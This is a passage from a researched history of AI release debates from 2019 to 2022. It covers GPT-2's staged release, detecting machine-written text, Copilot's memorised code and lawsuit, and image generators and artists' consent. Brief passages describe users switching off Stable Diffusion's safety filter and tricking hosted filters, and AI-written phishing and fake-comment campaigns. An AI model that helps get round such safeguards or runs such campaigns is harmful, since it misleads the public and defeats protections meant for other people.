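Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2 and had warned about their misuse. The day after the announcement, he published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), which estimated the cost of copying the model. OpenAI had trained its previous model on eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard estimated that a copy would need about 80 processors for a month, or roughly $50,000 of rented computing. He doubled that to allow for trial and error. He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months,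 and Zelikman expected one within a few months.

Both were about right. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size copy. Within days Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, published one. They put the cost of one training run at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate. The whole project cost considerably more, because finding good settings took many runs.

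Withholding the full model therefore delayed a public copy by about six months. Persuasion played a small part in this. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced that he would publish his own version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. The delay was always going to be temporary, though, and computing kept getting cheaper. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model of the same size in a day for $672.

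By November, OpenAI accepted that secrecy would no longer work. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that anyone motivated enough could replicate GPT-2 from what OpenAI had already published. Other organisations had already released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release of GPT-2 partly to give developers a full test case of the approach.

### Who gains from secrecy?

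If reproducing GPT-2 costs $100,000, withholding it keeps it from amateurs but not from governments. Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign power expanding its disinformation campaigns, and that the public would need the same tools to identify and respond to them. He compared releasing GPT-2 without warning to publishing a software flaw before anyone can fix it, but feared that withholding it would leave people with weaker defences. He ended by saying he did not know what OpenAI should do.

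The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment of them, and asked OpenAI to give academics the full model. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's results without the model.

On Hacker News, one user argued that restricting GPT-2 to organisations with the money to rebuild it would have the opposite of the intended effect. Another replied that states might misuse the model, but giving it to every amateur practically guaranteed misuse, citing the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks. Both attacks used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency.

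The two sides agreed on more than it seemed, but they disagreed about which attackers mattered most. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into low-skilled people, moderately skilled programmers, and well-resourced groups such as state agencies, and concluded that staged release would mostly affect the first two. People who expected mass nuisance therefore had much more reason to favour delay than people who expected state propaganda.

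### Would people get used to it, as they did to Photoshop?

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, where he was an editor. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as edited photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do, so the best defence is to make it as widely known as possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew this was possible. Zhang thought thirty years of Photoshop had done little comparable harm because everyone had heard of it.

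Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to misuse, but he based part of that argument on the wrong page of samples. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out the mistake, Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones than he had thought.

Zelikman replied that photographs usually support a claim made in words, so readers cannot become sceptical of text without becoming sceptical of nearly everything online. He considered three ways for people to adapt and disliked all three. Websites could verify every user, which would threaten anonymity. People could trust only those they knew, which would create echo chambers. Or they could write at greater length, which would stop working once models improved.

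Training helps people spot generated text, up to a point. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a tool that highlighted statistically unusual words raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. In another, university students who had discussed several examples did much better than crowdworkers, who did about as well as chance. But these readers knew some of the text was fake and were looking for it. Awareness also does little to protect people from false consensus, because a reader may know that machines wrote many of the comments on a forum and still not know which ones, or what real people think.

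### Was the danger mostly publicity?

Howard reported that many researchers in language processing thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract attention. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made this case in a blog post titled *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. He thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two, so he saw little sense in one of them treating its version as uniquely hazardous.

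Others made fun of the decision to withhold GPT-2. In February 2019, someone on r/MachineLearning asked, "Should I release my MNIST model or keep it closed source fearing malicious use?" MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that beginners practise on. One person in the fast.ai forum thread *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI* asked whether OpenAI should change its name, and another pointed out that people still drive and fly although cars and planes can kill.

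Howard agreed with the academics that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an existing design, but he thought they were overlooking its effect on laypeople. Every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it, and he thought people seldom prepare for a technology until they have seen it work.

The publicity distracted from the discussion OpenAI had wanted. According to The Next Web, few outlets covered the research itself, and AI researchers argued about the hyperbolic coverage instead of how to detect fake text. Solaiman and colleagues also found online discussions of how to misuse GPT-2, which they attributed to the media attention. They saw these discussions decline by mid-May.

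OpenAI's concern may still have been sincere. Several of its staff had written about malicious uses of AI a year earlier, and it spent nine months studying them. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also used a staged release, praised OpenAI's intentions in MIT Technology Review but doubted they warranted so much fanfare.

The episode still affects how people hear such warnings. In April 2026, as Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, the Hacker News user surprisetalk (2026) reposted a Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*. One commenter wanted a list of all such OpenAI moments and called years of overhyping funny and tiresome.

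### The evidence gathered in 2019

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether GPT-2 could fool people. They gave it the opening of a New York Times article and showed readers its continuations. According to OpenAI, 72% of one group found the continuations credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. A person had chosen which continuations to show, so the 72% reflects GPT-2's best output.

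In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced the person with a script that screened out common faults. Readers rated the articles for clarity, accuracy and believability, and the researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model partly because the gap between the two largest versions was small. That reasoning was sensible for this decision but is risky as a general rule. A developer who compares each model only with the last one released could reach a dangerous model through a series of small steps, none of which looked alarming.

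OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no sign that anyone was writing the software to do it, and those who discussed misuse tended to know little about machine learning. The monitoring is decent evidence about amateurs who plan in public but weak evidence about governments. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

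GPT-2 could produce propaganda. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained separate copies of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and each copy then wrote fairly consistently in the style of the ideology it was trained on.

OpenAI's best detector of machine-written text was right about 95% of the time, which would still produce many false alarms on a real website. If machines wrote 10,000 of a million posts, a detector that was 95% accurate on both machine and human writing would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people. OpenAI estimated that a usable system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. In January 2023 it released a detector for newer models that caught only 26% of machine-written text, and it withdrew the tool six months later.

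Another experiment offered some support for publishing models. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2, to write fake news and study how to catch it. Grover could tell its own articles from real ones with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors reached 73%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing such models would help defenders. Cohen made the same argument to MIT Technology Review, saying that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

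OpenAI's results partly contradict this. It built its 95% detector by training RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, on samples of GPT-2's writing. Defenders could get much of the benefit from samples alone, and OpenAI had published many of those in May. The Middlebury researchers also found that Grover missed most of the text from their retrained copies of GPT-2. Attackers can retrain a published model in the same way, so publication helps them too.

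### What became of the four misuses

The prediction about spam came true, though not with GPT-2. The security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that 51% of the spam it caught in April 2025 was AI-generated, compared with almost none before ChatGPT. In a 2024 experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked the link in phishing emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. The rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for generic phishing emails.

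The machine-written fake news that later appeared was mostly cheap, mass-produced content. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 unreliable AI-generated sites in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. Some of these sites published propaganda. DCWeekly, a site with links to Russia, began using OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023, and researchers at Clemson University found that it published more articles afterward without becoming less persuasive.

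Voices and video turned out to matter more than text for impersonation. In 2024 fraudsters took about $25 million from the engineering company Arup by faking its executives on a video call. In 2025 someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted foreign ministers and US politicians with messages that imitated his voice and writing style.

In October 2019, before GPT-2's full release, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used it to generate 1,001 comments and submitted them to a US government consultation on Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments submitted, and people he asked to identify the fakes did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew them. Because this was a test rather than an attack, it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding on misuse, but it supports Zelikman's claim that the technology was already good enough to fake a consensus.

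It is much less clear whether fake consensus has changed many minds. In 2024 OpenAI reported stopping five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models for tasks including writing comments. It said none had gained much of an audience. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum over several months without telling its members. Successful campaigns are the least likely to become known, so the apparent lack of influence should be treated with some caution.

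In May 2019 a Hacker News user worried that AI-written material would make the internet worthless, and guessed that the tipping point was about 40%. The web has become more tiresome to search but not worthless, even though the marketing firm Graphite estimates that AI was writing about half of new English-language web articles by November 2024. That estimate depends on an imperfect detector, and Graphite found that AI-written articles seldom appeared in Google's results.

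### Staged release after GPT-2

After releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and, from 2020, sold access to approved customers. This let it cut off anyone who misused the model, but outsiders never received the weights. Zhang had hoped that 2019 would not be the year machine learning turned from an open field into a closed one. For OpenAI it more or less was, since it did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. Other companies released much stronger models than GPT-2, so one laboratory's caution had limited effect on what the public could download.

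Clark, who had since co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the episode in his newsletter in 2024. He thought OpenAI had been right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about when they would arrive. He wrote that being able to imagine a harm does not mean being able to predict its date or severity, and he had become warier of policies that depend on one confident forecast. Timing matters a great deal for staged release because nine months of monitoring can catch a harm that appears within weeks, but most of the misuse OpenAI feared took at least four years to become common, and came from later models.

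## 2020 and 2021: bias, impact statements and code copied from public projects

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Since OpenAI was not going to release the model itself, critics turned to the questions of who controlled access to it and what it had learned from its training text. A year later the second question directly concerned many programmers, because GitHub Copilot had been trained on their code.

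### GPT-3 as a paid service

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places this kind of service towards the middle of a scale from fully closed to fully open. The company can limit how much each customer generates and cut off those who misuse the model, but outsiders learn less about how the model works. The first GPT-3 service let customers do little more than send a prompt and read the answer, and researchers had to work out the sizes of the versions on sale by testing them.

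OpenAI used this control in April 2021, when it found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It told the game's developer, Latitude, to stop this. Latitude added a filter, but it also blocked innocent stories, and players protested that staff could read their private ones.

People who objected to the secrecy around GPT-2 had mostly wanted to study the model, but with GPT-3 they also worried about commercial power. When Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left its board, wrote that this seemed like "the opposite of open". Solaiman found that after GPT-2, developers increasingly closed or restricted their language models, especially the more powerful ones from large companies. Some programmers built open alternatives. Connor Leahy, who had decided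 against publishing his copy of GPT-2, co-founded the volunteer group EleutherAI in July 2020, and by June 2021 it had published a model with six billion parameters.

Outsiders could still test GPT-3 for bias. Abubakar Abid and colleagues gave it the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" a hundred times, and 66 of the continuations involved violence. In its own paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported that for 83% of the 388 occupations tested, the model was more likely to continue with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. Programmers had already worried in 2018 about biased decisions from separate systems for hiring or lending. Now many companies could build products on GPT-3, and all of those products might inherit the same bias.

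### The NeurIPS impact statements

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper included 4,337 words on the model's wider effects, among them misuse, unfairness and energy use. This was the longest impact statement at NeurIPS 2020, the first year in which the conference required one from every author. The conference asked authors to cover both positive and negative outcomes. Its instructions were confusing, because it told authors both that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement and that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

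For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos put the accepted papers in random order. The first author read the impact statements one by one and grouped passages by theme. The team stopped at 300 statements, when reading more added little.

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
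| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6.3% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

These figures include benefits as well as harms, so the 19.3% includes both authors who thought a method would protect privacy and authors who feared it would help surveillance. Bias was the social problem authors raised most, but three-quarters did not raise it, and some who did said their work would reduce it. Nanayakkara and colleagues list no theme for loss of control or for the rights of people whose work is in training data.

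Many statements were vague. One warned that a method for cleaning up images could lead to "biases or failures" in other systems, but did not say what kind of bias. Another listed benefits and then added that the method, like any in reinforcement learning, might have military uses. Authors who mentioned timing usually said only whether the effects were immediate or distant. Some stated that their work had no negative effects.

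In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) counted words and recorded the subject and authors' institutions for all 1,898 papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively declined to provide a statement, with rates of 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The true rate was probably higher, because the team checked only statements of 60 words or fewer for opt-outs and assumed that anything longer was a real attempt. Words for "positive" also appeared more often than words for "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure.

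A compulsory impact statement is weak evidence that its author is worried. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year, respondents saw the statement as a "burden", and the vast majority had spent less than two hours on it. They also had little reason to describe a harm that might threaten their work or their employer's interests.

Comparing authors is more informative, because they all faced the same rule. The GPT-3 team could have written a one-paragraph impact statement but wrote about 25 times the average length, and the team included people who had worked mainly on social impact. The rule also showed that earlier papers' failure to discuss social harm was poor evidence that researchers didn't care about it. An earlier study had found that influential machine-learning papers hardly ever discussed such harm, but once the conference required a statement, nine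 out of ten papers at least attempted one.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021. Authors instead stated on a checklist whether they had discussed negative effects, and any discussion now counted toward the page limit. In 2024 the ICML conference began requiring impact statements, but not all of them are evidence of worry, because authors could paste in a sentence supplied by the conference saying that their work had many possible consequences and none that needed highlighting.

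### "Stochastic parrots" and the dispute at Google

Four days before NeurIPS 2020 opened, Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, wrote on Twitter that Google had fired her. Managers had asked her to withdraw a paper about the risks of language models or remove its Google authors' names. Gebru set conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google treated this as a resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had not allowed enough time for internal review and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

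About 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google said it fired her for breaching its security rules.

The dispute brought the paper far more attention than it would otherwise have had. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reports that search traffic for "large language models" went from zero to 100 the following week. The 100 is probably a relative score marking the busiest point, not a count of searches.

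Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. They began with the environmental harm from training, citing a published estimate that developing a single model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They pointed out that people in the Maldives, where rising seas are a threat, would bear some of the damage even though nobody was building comparable models in their language.

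Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of web text is not necessarily diverse, because young people and people in rich countries write more of it. Developers had collected so much text that they no longer knew what it contained. The researchers recommended building only datasets small enough to document properly.

The "stochastic parrot" in the paper's title is a system that strings together likely sequences of words without any reference to what they mean. Bender and colleagues thought language models did only this, and that people would take the output as meaningful because humans readily find meaning in fluent text. Readers could then be misled, or encounter racist and sexist ideas that the model had learned from the web.

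Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, replied that most of these problems had little to do with size. A small model trained on prejudiced text can produce prejudiced text too. He was largely right about bias, but his objection is weaker against the argument about documentation, since a team can read and describe a small dataset much more easily than hundreds of gigabytes of text.

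Google researchers including Dean published a reply on energy in April 2021. They calculated that the emissions estimate behind the most quoted figure, 284 tonnes, was 88 times too high for a company with data centres as efficient as Google's. But they also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, so the concern about larger models was still reasonable. Bender and colleagues had noted that running a popular model might eventually use much more energy than training it, which matters more now that hundreds of millions of people use chat assistants.

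The strongest evidence against the claim about understanding comes from later models. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without examples. The rules made correct answers look unlike ordinary text, so a model that relied only on familiar word patterns should have failed. The models' answers still shifted in the direction the rules required, and some matched a translation exactly. The researchers do not claim that models understand as people do, and they found that familiar phrasing still strongly influenced the output. They tested models such as GPT-4o, which is well behind the best models of 2026. Agents that write and repair software for hours are even harder to explain as repeating surface patterns.

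The warning about fluent text applies whether or not models understand language, because a reader who trusts a well-written error is misled either way. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues against linguists who demand that models show a deeper grasp of meaning, but it acknowledges that models present false information confidently.

The concerns about data have lasted too. OpenAI listed the main sources of GPT-3's training text, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how it had built the dataset. Further training has made openly offensive answers rarer but has not removed the underlying prejudice. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models which described Black Americans favourably still matched people who wrote in African American English with less prestigious jobs. *Position* (2026) raises a newer concern about data, that training models on other models'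 output makes them worse and that this threatens communities with few resources of their own.

### How Copilot repeated its training code

GitHub previewed Copilot on 29 June 2021. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. A programmer typed the beginning of a function and Copilot suggested the rest.

Like other language models, Copilot predicted one token (a word or fragment of one) at a time rather than looking up files and pasting from them. But if a passage appears many times in the training data, the model can give each next token a probability close to 100%. Small increases in these probabilities can make it much more likely to copy the passage exactly instead of writing something similar. If the model gives the original next token a probability of 90% at every step and picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the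 chance of repeating 100 tokens exactly is about 1 in 38,000. At 99% per token, the chance rises to about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100).

In July 2021 the Python developer Armin Ronacher posted a recording of Copilot reproducing a famous square-root function from the video game *Quake III Arena*, including the original programmer's swearing, and then adding the wrong licence. GitHub had tested the tool with its own staff and found that about 0.1% of suggestions repeated training code, mostly passages that appeared in many files. At that rate one programmer would see few copies, but 100 million suggestions would contain 100,000. In 2022 GitHub added an optional filter to block suggestions that matched public code.

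### Why open-source programmers objected

Open-source licences usually set conditions on reuse. A common one, as the Ninth Circuit explains in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), is that any copy must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Some licences also require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Copilot's suggestions came without a name or a licence, so programmers who wanted to comply could not tell whose code they were using.

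Until then, technologists had mostly worried about what AI might do to other people, such as voters or women in fake pornographic videos. Now many developers were complaining that a company had taken their own work. They had given the code away for free, so they mainly felt they had lost credit and the promise that others would share in return. Photographers had made a similar complaint in 2019, when they learned that IBM had used their Flickr pictures for research on face recognition, and artists would object to image generators in 2022.

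On launch day, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, responded on Hacker News that training AI on public data was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. He added that Copilot's output belonged to its user, as it would with a compiler. The comparison is weak because a compiler translates the user's own code into a form a computer can run, while Copilot could supply somebody else's code.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that anyone can study and change, called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" and paid for papers on the legal questions. In 2022 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, stopped using GitHub for its own work and urged others to leave. It asked why Microsoft had not trained Copilot on the code for Windows and Office if training did not harm the code's owner.

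Other supporters of open source thought the critics were asking for the wrong remedy. Julia Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who had worked on copyright reform, argued that short snippets of code are often not protected by copyright and that protecting them would hurt open-source developers too. By June 2022, more than 1.2 million programmers had tried the tool's preview, many more than are known to have left GitHub in protest.

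### Early tests of insecure code

In August 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University published tests of Copilot on 89 programming tasks, each of which could lead it to make a known kind of security mistake. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. One likely reason is that public code contains many of these mistakes, so a model trained to predict that code will sometimes reproduce them. The researchers had chosen risky tasks and did not give them to human programmers, so the 40% does not show how often Copilot failed in ordinary work or whether people would have done better.

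Two experiments in 2022 compared programmers with and without an AI assistant, and their results differed. In one, 58 students wrote a small program in C, and those with an assistant made serious security mistakes at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. In the other, a Stanford study of 47 people, those with an assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The second result resembles Bender and colleagues' worry about fluent text, since people may be less likely to check code that looks professional.

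### The lawsuit

Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022. Their main claims were that Copilot broke the licences' terms and violated a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing copyright information such as an author's name. They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement, so the case was unlikely to settle Friedman's claim about fair use.

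In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim about removed information for good but left the licence claims in place. He ruled that the programmers had not shown that the tools were likely to produce work identical to theirs, according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024). A reader of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, thought that applying the section of the law behind the dismissed claim to AI training was "a real stretch". In September 2024 the judge let the programmers appeal before the rest of the case was finished, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

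The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. It agreed that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and so had the right to sue. But it held that Copilot creates a new work that never had the author's name on it, rather than removing the name from an existing copy. The programmers' examples of nearly word-for-word copying did not change the result. The ruling makes this part of the law a poor remedy for anyone whose code a model repeats without credit.

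Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers. EFF had urged the court not to stretch a narrow law into a new source of copyright liability. The anonymous programmers wanted the opposite, so both sides included people who saw themselves as defending programmers.

The court refused to consider whether the companies had illegally removed authors' names while preparing the training data, because the programmers had raised that argument too late. The appeal did not include the licence claims, so the court also did not decide whether the companies had broken the terms on which the programmers shared their code.

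## 2022: image generators, consent and open release

The programmers who objected to Copilot in 2021 complained that a company had trained a model on their work without asking. Illustrators and photographers made the same complaint about image generators in 2022, and many also feared for their income. The image generators also revived the argument over GPT-2 about open release. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, behind a waiting list and filters, while Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download.

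### DALL-E 2 behind a waiting list

OpenAI began a private test of DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* reported that it produced pictures 1,024 pixels square, up from 256 in the first version in January 2021, and let users replace part of an existing picture. In the blog entry *Thursday, 23rd June 2022*, the programmer Willison (2022) described getting off the waiting list and having "an enormous amount of fun".

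OpenAI's precautions were mostly meant to prevent sexual, violent and fake political images. It removed explicit pictures from the training data, rejected some prompts and tried to stop the model from drawing recognisable faces of real people. It began admitting a million people from its waiting list in July and dropped the list in September.

Filtering sexual images out of the training data made gender bias worse, because those images disproportionately show women. OpenAI found that the word "woman" had become 14% rarer in the captions and "man" only 6% rarer, and it reweighted the remaining images to compensate. It also found that a request for a lawyer mostly produced white men. In July OpenAI announced that the pictures would be more diverse. Users soon suspected that OpenAI was adding words such as "black" or "female" to their prompts, because when they asked for a person holding a sign,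 those words sometimes appeared on the sign.

Sam Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, was unusually direct about jobs in *DALL•E 2* (Altman, 2022). He wrote that DALL-E 2 could create a complete picture, while Copilot was still far from creating a full program, and that this might be an early example of AI's effect on labour markets. He expected many new jobs but also thought AI would make some existing ones "not very relevant". He thought it now looked as if AI would replace creative work first and physical work last, the reverse of what people had once assumed.

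### Why nobody could recall Stable Diffusion

Stability AI also started with a limited release, offering the model to researchers first and promising a public release soon (*Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*). ActuIA, a French AI news site, put this first group at about 1,000 researchers and reported that more than 10,000 people had already tested the model through the chat service Discord. But somebody leaked the weights 12 days after Stability AI first offered hosted access, according to Solaiman. The public release followed on 22 August. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the one crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

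The weights were a file of a few gigabytes, and the model could run on a good home computer. Once other people have copied such a file, the publisher cannot delete or change their copies. A company that finds a problem in a hosted model can change it for every user at once, but with published weights it can only offer a new version, which users can decline.

Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blacked out a finished picture if it resembled any of 17 concepts. Later that year, Javier Rando and colleagues worked out that all 17 were sexual, so the filter ignored violence. Users could also turn the filter off, because it was a separate program running on a computer they controlled. DALL-E 2's filters ran on OpenAI's computers, so users could try to trick them but couldn't remove them. Leaving images out of the training data is harder to undo than adding a filter, but someone with the model's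 weights can still train it further on new images.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, defended the open release. According to the encyclopedia article *Stable Diffusion*, he believed that users were responsible for whether their conduct was "ethical, moral, and legal", and that the public would benefit overall. He also wanted to end large companies' control of image generation. Many programmers were enthusiastic for more practical reasons. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* reported that developers were already building apps with it. On Tildes, a small discussion site, commenters in the thread *stable diffusion public release a fully open text to image generator* compared prompts and noticed that users of the hosted test version gave up all rights to their pictures.

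In November Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0. The company had removed most sexual images from the training data and changed how the model processed text, which also made the model worse at imitating named artists. Many members of r/StableDiffusion complained that the company had crippled it. Mostaque replied that an open model should not be able to draw both children and nudity, since users could combine them. In a thread that hardmaru started on r/MachineLearning, early comments were instead about the slow demonstration and the lack of quality scores. People who disliked version 2.0 kept using the earlier one.

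### Artists' consent and income

Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures and captions that a German non-profit, LAION, had found by scraping the web. The music technology site CDM wrote that this raised questions of authorship and suggested that if "the Internet" liked the results, the internet had really made them. The technology writer Andy Baio helped build a search tool for 12 million of the training images so that people could look for familiar work. More than a million of the 12 million came from Pinterest, where users often post other people's pictures.

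Many captions in Stable Diffusion's training data named the artist, so the model learned to connect names with styles. In September 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, appeared about 93,000 times in one collection of Stable Diffusion prompts. Picasso's name appeared no more than about 2,000 times. Rutkowski worried that imitations would soon make his own work hard to find online. After version 2.0 stopped imitating his style well when prompted with his name, a user published an add-on that restored the imitation.

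Defenders of the generators, on Hacker News and elsewhere, often argued that a model learns from pictures much as an art student does. The comparison has some legal force, because copyright generally protects particular works and not a style. But no student can produce thousands of pictures a day in someone else's style, and artists worried about their income largely because of that volume. The model also sometimes reproduced its training images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures for each. Among the resulting 175 million pictures, they found near-copies of about a hundred training images. Copying was therefore rare, even for the images most likely to be copied.

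Artists protested in December 2022 by filling the portfolio site ArtStation with anti-AI images. Stability AI agreed to honour opt-outs in a future model, but these did not affect the model weights already released. By March 2023 the opt-outs covered 80 million images, mostly through agreements with image platforms.

The worry about income has proved fairly accurate. Ozge Demirci and colleagues found that after image generators appeared, job posts for image creation on a large freelance site fell by 17% relative to posts for manual work. The study covers one marketplace over a short period and doesn't show what happened to artists with regular employers.

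### The lawsuits over training images

Three American artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims continue, without deciding whether training on their pictures was fair use.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy, but the High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model's weights did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions that reproduced its watermarks, and later got permission to appeal on the copyright question. A week after the London ruling,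 a Munich court held nearly the opposite in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised, ruling that a model which can reproduce a work contains a copy of it.

LAION won a case in 2024, when a Hamburg court decided that an exception for scientific research allowed it to copy a photographer's picture while assembling its dataset. In the United States, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. The artists who objected first may benefit least from the law, because an illustrator whose style a model has absorbed has a much harder case to argue than a film company that can point to a recognisable Darth Vader.

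### What creators talked about

*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* covers 122,506 posts that mentioned AI, written between April 2022 and February 2025 on 80 Reddit forums for people who make pictures and other creative work. Two researchers sorted a sample of 900 conversations by hand into eight categories. A language model then sorted the full collection, and its labels matched the human ones for 81% of the test conversations.

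The model's accuracy was only 56% until the team included comments by bots. On some forums, a bot asks anyone who posts an AI picture for the prompt, and that request helped the model identify the type of post. The labels may be less reliable on forums without such a bot, although ethics was among the categories the model identified best.

Practical conversations about how to use the tools rose from 39 a month to more than 900 during 2022. Conversations about ethics rose from 13 in April to 67 in November. The researchers' figures imply roughly 72 AI conversations in April, so about 18% were about ethics. By October that share had fallen to 4.3%, although the number of ethics conversations was five times as high. The share rose to 8.3% in December, after ChatGPT's release and a craze for AI portraits made with the app Lensa.

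Of the 810 sampled conversations that were really about AI, 93 concerned ethics and responsible use:

| Main subject | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Effects on jobs, creative work and education | 36 |
| Misuse and safety | 17 |
| Bias | 11 |
| Copyright | 8 |
| Comparisons with human ability | 8 |
| Data privacy | 7 |
| AI companies' policies | 6 |

Livelihoods were clearly the most common topic, and copyright was a minor one even among people who make pictures. The second row includes people who complained that safety measures spoiled their results or who tried to get round them, so not everyone in it was worried about misuse. The sample drew equally on six broad topics and therefore does not show how common discussion of ethics was on the forums as a whole.

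The choice of forums probably made objections look rarer than they were. Many of the 80 forums were for users of particular tools, such as r/StableDiffusion. Practical questions averaged 59% of the conversation on these forums, compared with 43% on general art forums. Some art forums restricted AI posts, which pushed discussion towards places where people already liked the technology. Outside events also affected the counts. Ethics conversations fell from 411 in April 2023 to 196 in June, when Reddit users were protesting against new charges for access to the site's data, and other AI topics fell as well.

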